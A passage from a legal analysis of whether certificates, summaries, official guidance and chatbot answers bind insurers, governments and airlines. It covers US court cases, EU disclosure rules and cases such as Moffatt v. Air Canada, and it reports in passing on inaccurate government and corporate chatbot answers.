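Texas courts are less sympathetic to people who rely on certificates. In *Via Net* (2006), the state's supreme court wrote that those who take certificates at face value "do so at their own risk". Wooley (2007) quoted the passage in *Additional Insured Cannot Rely On Certificate of Insurance*. *Via Net* was about whether a company had sued too late, not whether an insurer had to provide cover. But the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit had already ruled on a similar certificate in *TIG Insurance Company v. Sedgwick James of Washington* (2002). According to a 2010 summary in Insurance Journal, the result was that a certificate does not create cover if the policy's terms rule it out.

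The same article describes a Texas case that had the opposite outcome. Omni Metals stored steel in another company's warehouse and received certificates that described the insurance as "All Risk" but did not mention the policy's exclusions. A fire then destroyed steel worth $2.6 million. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation by the insurance agency that had issued the certificates. In 2010 a Houston appeals court accepted that "All Risk" was a partial disclosure that gave a false impression, and that a disclaimer does not automatically prevent this. The case was then on appeal, but it shows how a material omission can create liability for whoever wrote the summary without changing the policy.

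Alabama's courts are the strictest about reliance on certificates. In *Alabama Elec. Coop. v. Bailey's Const* (2006), a power cooperative hired a contractor to remove ash from a pond and received certificates that listed it as an additional insured, but it was not on the policies. After a worker's death led to a lawsuit, the cooperative sued the contractor for misrepresentation. The Supreme Court of Alabama held that relying on the certificates was unreasonable because of their disclaimers and because the cooperative had never asked for the policy. An employee of the broker had testified that she would have handed it over only with "a lot of kicking and screaming", since it was "none of their business", but this did not excuse the cooperative's failure to ask.

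*Bailey's* is not a direct contrast to *T-Mobile*, because the defendant on appeal was a contractor and the cooperative did not argue that the broker had acted as the insurer's agent. In January 2025, however, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Alabama applied the same reasoning to an insurer in *Carla G. Mattson and James E. Mattson Trust v. Farudi*. According to the trust, which owned the property, its tenant had to insure the building and add the trust to the policy. The trust received a certificate listing it as an additional insured, and the tenant forwarded an email in which an agent had written, "This should work for your lessor". After severe weather damaged the building, the insurer paid only the tenant, who allegedly kept most of the money.

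The judge dismissed the trust's claim against the insurer. Under Alabama law, nobody can reasonably rely on an agent's statement if the policy contradicts it. The judge said that even an explicit email would have made no difference. On this view, a disclaimer hardly matters. The judge did not decide what happens if an insurer refuses to provide the policy.

Some states also regulate the certificates. Under the Alabama Administrative Code, an insurer or agent who issues a certificate to someone other than the policyholder must include a statement that it does not change the cover. A court would find it harder to dismiss that wording as boilerplate than a notice the insurer chose to print. The West Virginia Code's *Limitations on use* prohibits certificates that are false or misleading or that purport to change the policy. In a case like *Marlin*, the school board could cite this provision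 to argue that the certificate was unlawful, and the insurer could reply that an unlawful certificate should not create cover.

### A chatbot answer with a warning under it

In another version of the slow-leak case, the sentence "water damage is covered" came from the insurer's own chatbot, with "AI can make mistakes" printed underneath. The homeowner cancelled the separate leak policy because of that answer and now wants the missing $20,000 from the insurer.

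The group insurance cases give the policy owner limited help. *Fittro* refused to enforce a disclaimer when the law requires the certificate and the certificate is the only document the employee is likely to see. A chatbot's answer will often meet neither condition, since the insurer offers the chatbot voluntarily and the owner usually has access to the policy. A court is therefore unlikely to treat the answer as part of the contract. The owner would have to prove reliance, which Lee did not. *Romano* might be a better precedent, because an insurer that promotes a chatbot for understanding a policy should know that customers will rely on it. But *Romano* concerned group insurance, so a court would have to extend it to an individual policy.

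The California court blamed the insurer for language it had selected. Here, nobody at the insurer chose the words "water damage is covered", but the insurer did choose the model, the documents it can read and the questions it may answer. Those choices would justify holding the insurer responsible, much as the insurer in *Lee* was responsible for sending out the wrong form. They do not make the answer a contract term, so *contra proferentem* might only help the owner show that it was reasonable to read the sentence as covering all water damage.

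Apparent authority is easier to extend to an insurer's chatbot. Software is not a legal agent in the ordinary sense, but a court could treat the chatbot's answers as the insurer's own statements, or ask whether the insurer's conduct made them appear authorized. An insurer that puts a chatbot on its website under its own name and invites questions about cover gives customers good reason to think the answers are authorized. A warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't change that, because it concerns the accuracy of the answers, not the chatbot's authority to give them. The argument is weaker if the owner asked a general-purpose chatbot that also sells the insurer's policies.

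*T-Mobile*'s treatment of disclaimers helps the owner less than it first appears. The AI warning is general and the answer about water damage is more specific, but the majority said it was not holding all disclaimers ineffective. The certificate's disclaimers failed because they completely contradicted its promise. "AI can make mistakes" does not contradict the chatbot's answer, since the warning is true whether or not the answer is right. Enforcing the warning also would not make the chatbot pointless, because a fallible answer can still help the owner find the right clause.

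The warning is therefore more likely to matter as evidence of whether it was reasonable to rely on the answer. The owner can argue that a notice under every answer doesn't show which ones to check. The insurer can reply that looking up one clause takes a few minutes, and that anyone about to cancel another policy should do it. That reply is less convincing here because the policy is hard to read. The owner would have to find the gradual-leak exclusion in the main form and then the endorsement that partly reverses it.

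Timing could also be a problem, because the West Virginia exception that saved the school board covers misrepresentations made when a policy begins, and this owner asked about leaks after buying. The court said its list of exceptions was incomplete, and the reason for this one applies equally well to someone who gives up other insurance halfway through the year. But an owner who had asked while choosing a policy would have a safer claim.

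The wording of the notice could change the result. These are predictions about a court that follows *T-Mobile*, for an owner who has received the answer "water damage is covered":

| Notice beside the answer | Likely value to the insurer |
|---|---|
| "This answer confers no rights" | Low, because it tries to cancel a specific statement with a general one |
| "AI can make mistakes" | Limited, because it gives a reason for caution but does not tell the owner what to check |
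| "This answer does not take your endorsements into account" | Higher, because it identifies a real gap without contradicting the answer |
| "Slow leaks have different rules: see page 14 and your endorsement" | High, because it corrects the false impression before the owner acts |

An Alabama court might not need to consider the notice, because the policy contradicts the answer and the owner could have read the policy. Expecting the owner to read it seems inconsistent with offering a chatbot because customers find policies difficult to read. But customers consult human agents for the same reason, and Alabama expects them to check those agents' statements against the policy.

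## Official explanations that do not bind the government

The insurer in the *T-Mobile* case was bound by its agent's certificate, but the US government usually is not bound by what its staff tell people, even when it is the insurer.

### Reseeded wheat in Idaho

In March 1945, farmers in Bonneville County, Idaho, applied to insure 460 acres of spring wheat with the government-owned Federal Crop Insurance Corporation. They told the corporation's local agent, a committee, that they were reseeding 400 of those acres, which means planting spring wheat on land already sown with winter wheat. The committee advised them that the whole crop was insurable. The written application did not mention the reseeding, and the corporation accepted it in May.

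Drought destroyed most of the crop in July. The corporation then learned of the reseeding and refused to pay, because its regulations excluded reseeded wheat. The corporation had published these rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, nearly seven weeks before the farmers applied. An Idaho jury awarded the farmers their loss on all 460 acres, and the state's highest court upheld the award.

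In *Federal Crop Ins. Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the corporation. Justice Felix Frankfurter assumed that the farmers had reasonably believed the committee and could have recovered from a private insurer. But Congress had let the corporation set its terms by regulation, and had made publication in the Federal Register count as legal notice to everyone. The regulations therefore bound the farmers, even if the farmers had never heard of them.

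Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, called it "an absurdity" to hold that every farmer knows what the Federal Register contains. A farmer who read it all would "never get time to plant any crops". The corporation's own agents seemed unaware of the exclusion too. Jackson wanted to hold government insurers to the principles of fair dealing that states applied to private ones, under which the papers exchanged by the parties must contain the whole contract. The farmers' application stated that the regulations were part of the contract, but some state courts have refused to enforce similar clauses in group insurance certificates.

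An award for the whole crop might have exceeded the farmers' reliance loss. Private companies apparently considered this kind of crop insurance too risky to sell, so the farmers would not have found another insurer even with accurate advice. At most, that advice might have saved them the cost of reseeding.

### An outdated pension form

Charles Richmond, a Navy welder in San Diego, retired in 1981 on a disability pension because of poor eyesight, and later drove a school bus part-time. When he retired, the law said he would lose the pension if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay in two consecutive years. In 1982 Congress changed the test to a single year.

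Richmond had a chance to work overtime in 1986, so he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist described the two-year rule and gave him a form that stated it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which ran the pension program, had written the form in 1981, when it was correct. Richmond went back in January 1987 and received the same wrong advice. His 1986 earnings of $19,936 were over the limit, so OPM stopped his pension for six months, which cost him $3,993.

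In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that wrong advice from the government cannot entitle anyone to money from the Treasury that a statute denies them. An appeals court had ordered the Office of Personnel Management to pay Richmond, but seven justices voted to reverse, and Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote the Court's opinion. Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, dissented. Marshall thought it unfair to make Richmond pay for the government's error, because he had asked the right question, received the answer in an official publication and relied on it.

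Justice John Paul Stevens rejected Kennedy's reasoning but voted for the same result, partly because of *Merrill* and partly because Richmond's extra wages had reduced his loss. Richmond earned about $7,400 more in 1986 than his average for the previous four years, so the bad advice may even have left him with more money, though he had to work overtime for it. Stevens also described a hypothetical disabled serviceman who joins the reserves after officials promise that his pension is safe, and then loses it permanently because of a brief call-up. He doubted that the Court would apply its rule to that man, but Kennedy's opinion has no exception for hardship.

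### Three premises and their critics

Together, the two rulings rest on the premises that only Congress can authorize spending, that published rules give notice to everyone, and that estoppel would let officials change the law.

The Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out money only under "Appropriations made by Law". Congress had set aside the pension fund for benefits "as provided by" the pension statute, and the statute excluded Richmond for those six months. Kennedy concluded that a court therefore had no money to award him. Stevens replied that Congress appropriates money for programs, not for individual payments, so even a pension paid by mistake comes out of a valid appropriation. Marshall added that courts sometimes read fairness exceptions into strict statutes. In *Moser* (1951), a foreigner had claimed an exemption from military service after the State Department told him that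 this would not bar him from citizenship. The statute did bar him, but the Court let him become a citizen because of what the department had told him.

Stevens has the better reading of the Constitution, but that alone would not entitle Richmond to payment, because a court would still need a reason to disregard the earnings limit. *Moser* provides one, although no Treasury money was at stake in that case.

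The second premise prevents people from escaping a rule by not reading it. It is less convincing when someone asks the government about the rule and gets a wrong answer. The board that first heard Richmond's appeal presumed that he would have learned of the change if he had asked OPM instead of the Navy. That is doubtful, because the outdated form was OPM's. A farmer could now have an AI model search the Federal Register, but would still bear the loss if the model missed the exclusion.

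Kennedy feared that estoppel would let officials who disliked a limit on benefits override it by telling the public that it didn't apply. He also expected endless litigation over "real and imagined" bad advice. He thought agencies would respond by giving less advice, which would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. Marshall answered that judges could reserve estoppel for serious injustices. Lower courts had been open to such claims for almost 30 years, with no noticeable drain on public funds.

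Kennedy replied that Congress can compensate misled people itself, and sometimes does. In 1981 the Court rejected a claim for Social Security benefits by someone who had not applied in time. Eight years later, Congress let people who fail to apply because of misinformation from an "officer or employee" of the Social Security Administration count as having applied when they received the misinformation. A chatbot is neither an officer nor an employee, so a court would have to decide whether that protection covers its answers.

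The first premise applies equally to a chatbot's answer and a clerk's. The third is stronger in one respect for a chatbot, because enforcing its answer could let a software error override a statute without any official having considered the question. The worry about imagined claims is weaker, since a transcript shows what the chatbot answered. But there could be more real claims, because one faulty model can mislead thousands of people.

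A person cannot avoid the rule by suing for negligent misrepresentation, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows many suits over wrongs by federal employees, excludes misrepresentation claims. OPM has since cited *Richmond* in denying an employee's annual leave claim based on mistaken official advice. But *Richmond* covers only claims for public money, and the Court left open whether estoppel could ever succeed in other cases. Someone the government fines for following its own advice therefore has a better argument than someone seeking a benefit.

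### Tax answers that are right for most people

Two law professors, Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, studied "automated legal guidance", their term for the online tools and chatbots that US agencies use to explain the law. *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) describes their research, which covered tools across the federal government from 2019 through 2023. They found a pattern they call "simplexity", in which the government explains complex law as though it were simple, without pointing out the complexity or changing the law to remove it. Blank and Osofsky (2023) criticize Emma, the immigration service's chatbot, for answering some questions too narrowly.

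The Interactive Tax Assistant of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) asks a taxpayer set questions and then displays an answer. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble 2025) discusses an example from Blank and Osofsky in which an employee of a large company asks whether the cost of an MBA is deductible. The answer first suggests that it is, and only later adds that employees can no longer deduct educational expenses. A pension administrator who presented a limit this way could violate the Labor Department's rule on how prominently limits must appear.

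In another example, the tool asks a student with a swimming scholarship how much of it was payment for services she had to perform. She answers "All", because she has to stay fit for meets and may have to appear at fundraisers. The tool then tells her that the scholarship is taxable, which may be wrong. The question sounds ordinary, and she has no way to know that "services" is a legal term here.

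Blank and Osofsky suspect that the IRS accepts some wrong answers so that it can give simple ones that suit most taxpayers. That approach is reasonable for a leaflet but harder to defend in a tool that asks about a taxpayer's circumstances, because people will assume that the answer takes those circumstances into account.

Neither the employee nor the student can hold the IRS to the tool's answer. If the employee deducts the cost of the MBA and the IRS finds the error, the employee owes the tax and interest, and perhaps a penalty. Relying on the tool may help show the "reasonable cause" and "good faith" that can excuse a penalty, but it doesn't reduce the tax. If the student overpays and finds out after the deadline for correcting her return, relying on the tool will not get her more time.

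The IRS does let taxpayers rely on a letter ruling, a written decision about a particular transaction. The taxpayer must pay a fee, disclose all the relevant facts and carry out the transaction as described. A taxpayer with a good adviser can therefore buy an answer that the IRS will generally honor, while most people have only the free tool.

Blank and Osofsky propose protecting reliance on fixed text more than reliance on answers tailored to a user's input, since the quality of a tailored answer depends on that input. Cauble objects that the IRS can foresee every result of the Interactive Tax Assistant, because its questions and answers are fixed. With generative AI, the IRS could not predict what answer each taxpayer would get. Under Blank and Osofsky's proposal, reliance on generated answers would probably get little protection, even though those answers look the most personal. An agency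 would then have little incentive to test generative AI, because it would bear the least responsibility for the tool it has the least control over.

### What users believe, and what agencies should tell them

Many people assume that official guidance protects them. In *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance*, Cauble (2026) surveyed 2,191 US adults about fictional taxpayers who had consulted an IRS publication, the Interactive Tax Assistant or the telephone helpline. The publications and the tool's answers were real, but the helpline conversations were invented. Depending on the group, 29% to 95% of respondents interpreted the guidance in a way that was probably or possibly legally wrong.

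In the two scenarios where the guidance was too generous, 41% and 48% of respondents thought the taxpayer would escape penalties. In the two where it was too strict, 56% and 52% thought the taxpayer would get extra time to correct a return. Respondents who misread the guidance were about as confident as those who read it correctly. The survey did not find that people were more confident in the automated tool than in the publications.

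The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedures, has warned that people might rely too much on answers that seem personalized. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) notes that agencies generally take the position that users cannot rely on automated guidance tools. It recommends that agencies state this position prominently, including in a dated written record that each user can obtain. It also recommends that they consider accepting good-faith reliance as a defense against penalties.

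A prominent announcement would correct the false belief that Cauble found, but the reader would still bear the loss. The penalty defense would do more, because it would spare the reader the penalty, though not the tax. *Richmond* should not bar this defense, because a taxpayer who uses it is not asking for money from the Treasury.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in the fall of 2023, using Microsoft's AI service. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that, when reporters asked, the chatbot said a business could take its workers' tips or refuse cash, both of which are illegal. Quartz quotes another answer: "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance." According to the city's own website, turning such tenants away had been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions.

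After the first report, the city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it replied "Yes".

*Merrill* and *Richmond* concern federal money, so they don't settle whether the city could fine an owner who followed the chatbot's advice. The city might decide not to fine the owner, but the workers, who had no part in the chatbot's mistake, could still claim the tips.

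The chatbot's answers were still unreliable two years after its launch. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot said it had no information about business trash disposal, then gave a detailed answer when auditors repeated the question. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. The city claimed accuracy above 95%, but the auditors calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025 when they counted every question asked.

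The city had taken the chatbot down by February 4, 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani had called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). He said the aim was to save money.

### Government assistants in 2025 and 2026

Other governments have kept their assistants and left users to check the answers. The UK government added GOV.UK Chat, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, to its mobile app in May 2026, hoping to relieve pressure on existing services (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). The *GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions* (2025) state, "You are responsible for checking the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers." The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) adds that the tool "does not attempt to provide advice", but someone who asks whether they qualify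 for free childcare may not see how an answer differs from advice.

In the United States, the Treasury's tax inspector general examined the IRS's chatbots. *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) reports that wrong answers could lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns. The inspector general also found the IRS's data on chatbot performance unreliable, according to *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026). The IRS therefore can't tell how well them chatbots work, although taxpayers bear most of the harm when the chatbots fail.

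GOV.UK Chat makes checking easier because it uses only GOV.UK pages and links to them under each answer. According to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), answers that the tool's developers rated inaccurate had often dealt with only part of the question. A reader who opens the linked page may find a condition the answer left out, but GOV.UK guidance is itself only a summary of the law.

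## Laws that make the issuer answer for a short summary

Governments rarely pay compensation when their own explanations are wrong, but they regulate the summaries that private companies write. The EU and the United States require issuers of certain investments and insurance products to give buyers a short standard summary. Only some of these laws entitle a misled buyer to compensation.

### The EU key information document

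Someone in the EU considering an investment fund, a structured bond or life insurance with an investment element should first receive a key information document of at most three A4 sides (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) No 1286/2014*, 2014). The regulation doesn't cover home insurance or workplace pensions, so it would not have helped the homeowner with the leaking pipe or CIGNA's employees.

The document must be "accurate, fair, clear and not misleading" and consistent with the binding contract documents. Under Article 11, an investor who wants compensation has to show that:

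1. the document was misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent with the relevant parts of the binding documents, or did not meet the content requirements in Article 8;
2. the investor relied on it when investing in that product; and
3. this reliance caused a loss.

The claim is against the issuer, which the regulation calls the manufacturer. Article 11 leaves the meaning of "loss" and "damages" to national law. It does not mention intent or carelessness, but a national court might still ask whether the issuer was at fault.

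The issuer can't contract out of its obligations, because Article 11 prohibits clauses that limit or waive them. US state courts disagree about disclaimers on insurance certificates, but here legislation has largely settled the matter. A warning on the document might still help an issuer argue that the investor did not rely on its contents.

Inconsistency is thus a legal test in its own right. Proof that the summary differs from the contract can support a claim for damages under Article 11, although it does not change the contract. A member who proves such a difference between a summary and a plan under ERISA must still identify an applicable remedy.

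For the knee patient, compensation for the loss came to less than the promised benefit, but it can also come to more. A ten-year savings product might protect the buyer's capital only if she keeps it to the end, while its key information document states "your capital is protected" and omits the condition. She invests €20,000, withdraws after four years and gets €15,000. If the document had been accurate, she would have put the money in a savings account and had €21,000, so her reliance loss is €6,000. A court that enforced the sentence as a contract term would give her only €5,000, the difference between what she received and her protected capital.

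Article 11 does not cover everyone misled by the document. It doesn't help an investor who would have bought the product anyway and relied on the document only when she decided to withdraw early, because it covers reliance "when making an investment". It also doesn't help someone who decided not to invest because the document understated the product's benefits. If the product is an insurance contract, the insurer owes these obligations to the policyholder and not to the beneficiary, so a widow in Pearl Humphrey's position could not use Article 11. The article does not rule out other claims under national law in any of these cases.

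The reference to Article 8 matters for omissions, because leaving out a term is not obviously "inconsistent" with a contract. Article 8 lists what the document must contain, including the limits of any capital protection, "in particular with respect to the timing of when it applies". The invented document fails that requirement even if a court finds that it doesn't contradict the contract.

All of this applies if a model drafts the document, because Article 11 is about what the document contains, not how the issuer produced it. Article 11 also covers translations, so an issuer that has a model translate the document into Polish is liable if the model drops a "not" and an investor loses money as a result.

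An answer from the issuer's chatbot is neither a key information document nor a translation of one, but it probably counts as marketing if the chatbot is used for sales. Under Article 9, marketing communications with specific information about a product may not contradict its key information document or play down the document's importance. A sales chatbot's answers would therefore have to match the key information document, which in turn has to match the contract. Article 9 doesn't give investors a claim for damages, so they would need one under national law.

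### The prospectus summary

EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1129* (2017) usually requires a company that offers shares or bonds to the public in the EU to publish a prospectus, which can run to hundreds of pages, with a summary of up to seven. The people responsible for the summary are liable if, "when read together with the other parts of the prospectus", it misleads investors, contains errors, is inconsistent or doesn't provide the key information that investors need. The directive that this regulation replaced had the same test, as *Drawing up of the prospectus* (2011) shows.

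The words "read together" are ambiguous when the summary omits something. Suppose a bond's summary states that the parent company guarantees repayment, but page 140 of the prospectus adds that the guarantee ends if the parent sells the business. The issuer can argue that the two parts together aren't misleading, because anyone who reads both learns the truth. The investor can argue that a court should compare the summary with the rest of the prospectus, which would reveal the omission.

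The investor's reading makes more sense. If including a fact in the full prospectus excused omitting it from the summary, the key-information test would apply only to facts missing from the whole prospectus, and a prospectus missing those facts would itself be defective. But the warnings that every summary must carry give the issuer some support, since one is that investors should base their decision on the prospectus as a whole. Another warning, reproduced by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, is that an investor who sues may have to pay to translate the prospectus before the case begins, which could deter someone with a small loss.

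*The Summary and Risk Factors*, a chapter in a book on the prospectus rules, points out that the summary must be accurate and not misleading but also concise, with no more than 15 risk factors. Issuers therefore have to choose what to omit, and may be liable if they choose badly. The U.S. Supreme Court avoided this problem for pension plans by refusing to make summaries binding. The EU does hold issuers liable for the summary, but only for defects serious enough to meet the test.

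### The insurance product information document

For home, car, travel and other non-life insurance, the EU requires an insurance product information document, normally two sides of A4. The Insurance Distribution Directive requires it to be "accurate and not misleading", according to EIOPA, the EU's insurance regulator. The document's most important contents are the main insured and excluded risks and the parties' obligations, according to the legal publisher i-law. A home insurance document that left out the exclusion for gradual leaks would probably break these rules, because the exclusion affects a common type of claim.

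But the directive has no equivalent of Article 11. National regulators can penalize the insurer, while the homeowner has to rely on national contract or insurance law, which varies by country.

The document also has to state prominently that the complete information is in other documents. EIOPA's *Reference to complete pre-contractual and contractual information* gives the position of this notice as immediately below the insurer's name. Because the law dictates the notice, as Alabama's does for certificates, a court may hesitate to disregard it. But it is as general as "AI can make mistakes" and doesn't tell the homeowner to look up slow leaks. It also appears on every such document, accurate or not, so it should not excuse an insurer that left out a main exclusion.

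### The US Summary of Benefits and Coverage

Since 2012, US health insurers and employers' health plans have had to provide a Summary of Benefits and Coverage, which is separate from the SPD and much shorter. The 2010 Affordable Care Act limited it to four pages in type no smaller than 12-point, and regulators interpreted this as four double-sided pages. The summary must accurately describe the coverage, including its exceptions and limits.

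The government's template is a table of common medical events, such as a hospital stay, with columns for the cost at a network provider, the cost elsewhere, and limitations and exceptions. It also includes the sentence "This is only a summary", and the statute requires a statement that the coverage document contains the governing terms.

The government can fine an insurer or plan up to $1,000 per enrollee, adjusted for inflation, for willfully failing to provide the required information. Employers can also owe a tax of $100 a day for each person affected, with relief for some unintentional failures. The government keeps this money, and the section of the law that created the summary gives a misled patient no claim for damages.

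A patient may be able to sue under another law. Congress incorporated these rules into ERISA, so a member of an employer's plan can sue over a violation. But if her plan does not promise the benefit, she still has to argue for estoppel, reformation or surcharge. ERISA does not cover someone who bought a policy individually, but that person can try a claim under state law.

The word "willfully" matters more when a model writes the summary. If the model leaves out a limit and nobody notices, the plan has hardly acted willfully, so the fine gives plans little reason to check a model's work. A plan that kept using the model after members complained would find it harder to argue that it hadn't acted willfully.

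### One omission under four laws

Each law covers different products, so the same error takes a different form under each. In every row of the table, the summary promises a protection but omits an exclusion that the binding document states clearly.

| Summary | What it omits | Claim provided by the law itself | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key information document | Capital protection ends if the investor withdraws early | Yes, for loss from relying on the document when investing | The investor recovers if she can prove reliance and loss |
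| Prospectus summary | The parent's guarantee ends if it sells the business | Yes, through national liability rules | Uncertain, because the issuer will point to page 140 |
| Insurance product information document | The policy excludes gradual leaks | No | The insurer may face a penalty, and the homeowner needs a claim under national law |
| Summary of Benefits and Coverage | The plan pays at most $20,000 at hospitals outside its network | No | The plan may be fined if the omission was willful, and the patient needs a claim under ERISA or state law |

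None of the four laws turns the summary into the contract. The investor with the savings product is in the best position, but even she must prove that she relied on the document, which John Lee did not have to do when he claimed under the certificate in his lock box.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to revise the key information document, which will open with a section called "Product at a glance". Past performance will become the default way to show returns, with forecasts only in exceptional cases, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU RIS View* (2025). Linklaters, another law firm, adds that issuers may be able to put some details behind a link or click.

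The European Parliament approved the revision on November 12, 2026. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, Parliament's lead negotiator, said it would help people without a master's degree in finance, according to Renew Europe's *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026). The same day, Parliament rejected a companion directive on investor protection by 15 votes. The directive would have required "finfluencers", people who promote investments on social media, to disclose their deals with issuers. It is now with the Council, which represents the member states, according to *Plenary round-up* (2026) by EPRS, Parliament's research service. German insurers and other financial associations want the Commission to withdraw the plans altogether, according to *Versicherer wollen Rückzug bei der EU-Kleinanlegerstrategie* (2026).

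The amendments seem to leave Article 11 unchanged. BILL's *Packaged retail and insurance-based investment products (PRIIPs)* does not list it among the amended provisions, though it does list the deletion of a compulsory warning that some products are "not simple and may be difficult to understand". It also gives an 18-month delay before the new rules apply, so they would start in mid-2028 at the earliest. BILL is an AI system and carries a notice that it may make errors, so an issuer should check its list against the Official Journal, where the EU publishes the authentic text of its laws. Even EUR-Lex's consolidated versions, which merge a law with its amendments, carry a notice that they have "no legal effect".

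The new opening section will summarize the key information document, which is itself a summary. As part of that document, it should fall under Article 11. But if it omits an exclusion that appears two pages later, a court may have to decide whether the later page cures the omission, as with the prospectus. Layered documents raise the same question if the exclusion is one click away. A court should be slow to accept the defense that the exclusion appeared elsewhere, since the section is meant to help people who won't read further.

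In November 2025 the Commission proposed revising the disclosure rules for sustainable investments in a way that would also amend the key information document regulation, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Council agrees position on simpler transparency rules for sustainable financial products* (2026) explains. Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on the proposal a year later. ESMA has examined whether the EU should further harmonize national liability rules for prospectuses.

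No known regulatory guidance covers writing any of these four documents with AI. The closest is probably ESMA's 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, under which a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. The statement is consistent with Article 11 but doesn't specify how much checking by an issuer is enough.

### What a template does that a free-form answer doesn't

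A template makes some omissions easier to spot. If the key information document has nothing under "How long should I hold it and can I take money out early?", anyone can see the omission without reading the contract. Readers have no such cue when a chatbot writes three fluent paragraphs about the same product and never mentions early withdrawal.

This works better for topics than for individual terms. An insurer can list five exclusions under "What is not insured?" and leave out the sixth, and the section will still look complete. The US health template is stronger because it has a separate cell for the cost of surgery outside the network. The plan has to fill in that cell, and a false entry is easier to prove than an omission.

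Templates also make products comparable, which is one of the EU regulation's stated aims. Key information documents all cover the same questions in the same order, while chatbot answers about two products may not, particularly if the buyer worded the questions differently. Because the issuer writes the document before anyone buys, others can examine it in advance. EU countries may require issuers to send key information documents to the regulator before a product goes on sale, and EIOPA developed the insurance document's format after consumer testing. A regulator can test a chatbot with sample questions but cannot read in advance every answer that customers will get.

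A single dated text helps the investor in court too, because she can show what the issuer told her without needing a stored transcript.

Templates have their own drawbacks. A poor design affects every document that uses it, and the move from forecasts to past performance suggests that EU legislators had lost confidence in part of their own template. A template also can't be adapted to a reader's circumstances, such as when a homeowner is about to cancel another policy.

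An issuer could combine the two by having a model fill in the required headings, checking the result against the contract, and letting a chatbot answer questions from the approved text. The chatbot could show the relevant section in full beside each answer. An investor who asked whether money in the savings product is safe would then see the section on taking it out early, even if they had not asked about that.

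## Moffatt v. Air Canada: a chatbot that contradicted the airline's own page

Few laws specifically address a chatbot's wrong answer, so most misled customers must rely on general rules such as negligent misrepresentation. The best-known decision applying that rule to a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim over two plane tickets decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

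### The answer and the link inside it

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by sending a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

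The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel". According to that page, the policy did not apply to requests made after travel was complete.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day for $794.98 and, on November 16, a ticket home for $845.38 (all amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars). Over the phone, an Air Canada agent had quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the agent explained when to apply. Moffatt applied on November 17 and later sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" but pointed out the link, and the airline did not pay the refund.

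The flight home left on November 18, the day after Moffatt applied, so the linked page may not have ruled out a discount on that ticket. The decision doesn't discuss this.

### The five elements

Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term "negligent misrepresentation", but tribunal member Christopher Rivers recognized the claim from the facts. The claim required Moffatt to prove a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, negligence, reasonable reliance and a loss.

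Rivers found a duty of care because Air Canada was selling a service to a consumer. The airline argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is his, although *Courts to Companies*, a business press article from PYMNTS, attributes the idea directly to the airline. The airline's actual argument was no better, since it would also have excused any mistake by its telephone staff.

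Rivers answered that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email exchange among lawyers, Hoyle (2024) thought the airline would have lost even if the chatbot had been a separate person. By putting the chatbot on the site to answer customers, Air Canada gave it apparent authority, much as Selective did with its agent in the *T-Mobile* case.

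The airline had conceded that the answer was misleading, and the answer plainly contradicted the linked page. If the chatbot had replied only that Air Canada offers bereavement fares, Moffatt would have had the harder task of proving that leaving out the deadline made a true sentence misleading.

On negligence, Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline replied that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site, which does not show that anyone had checked the chatbot. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers more or less inferred carelessness from the error. That inference is reasonable for a prewritten reply, which someone could have checked before customers saw it, but a generative model can produce a new wrong answer even after careful testing. Nothing in the decision shows that a model invented the refund rule,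 although PYMNTS treats the case that way, and the exchange took place a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. A company with good testing records would have more to argue than Air Canada did.

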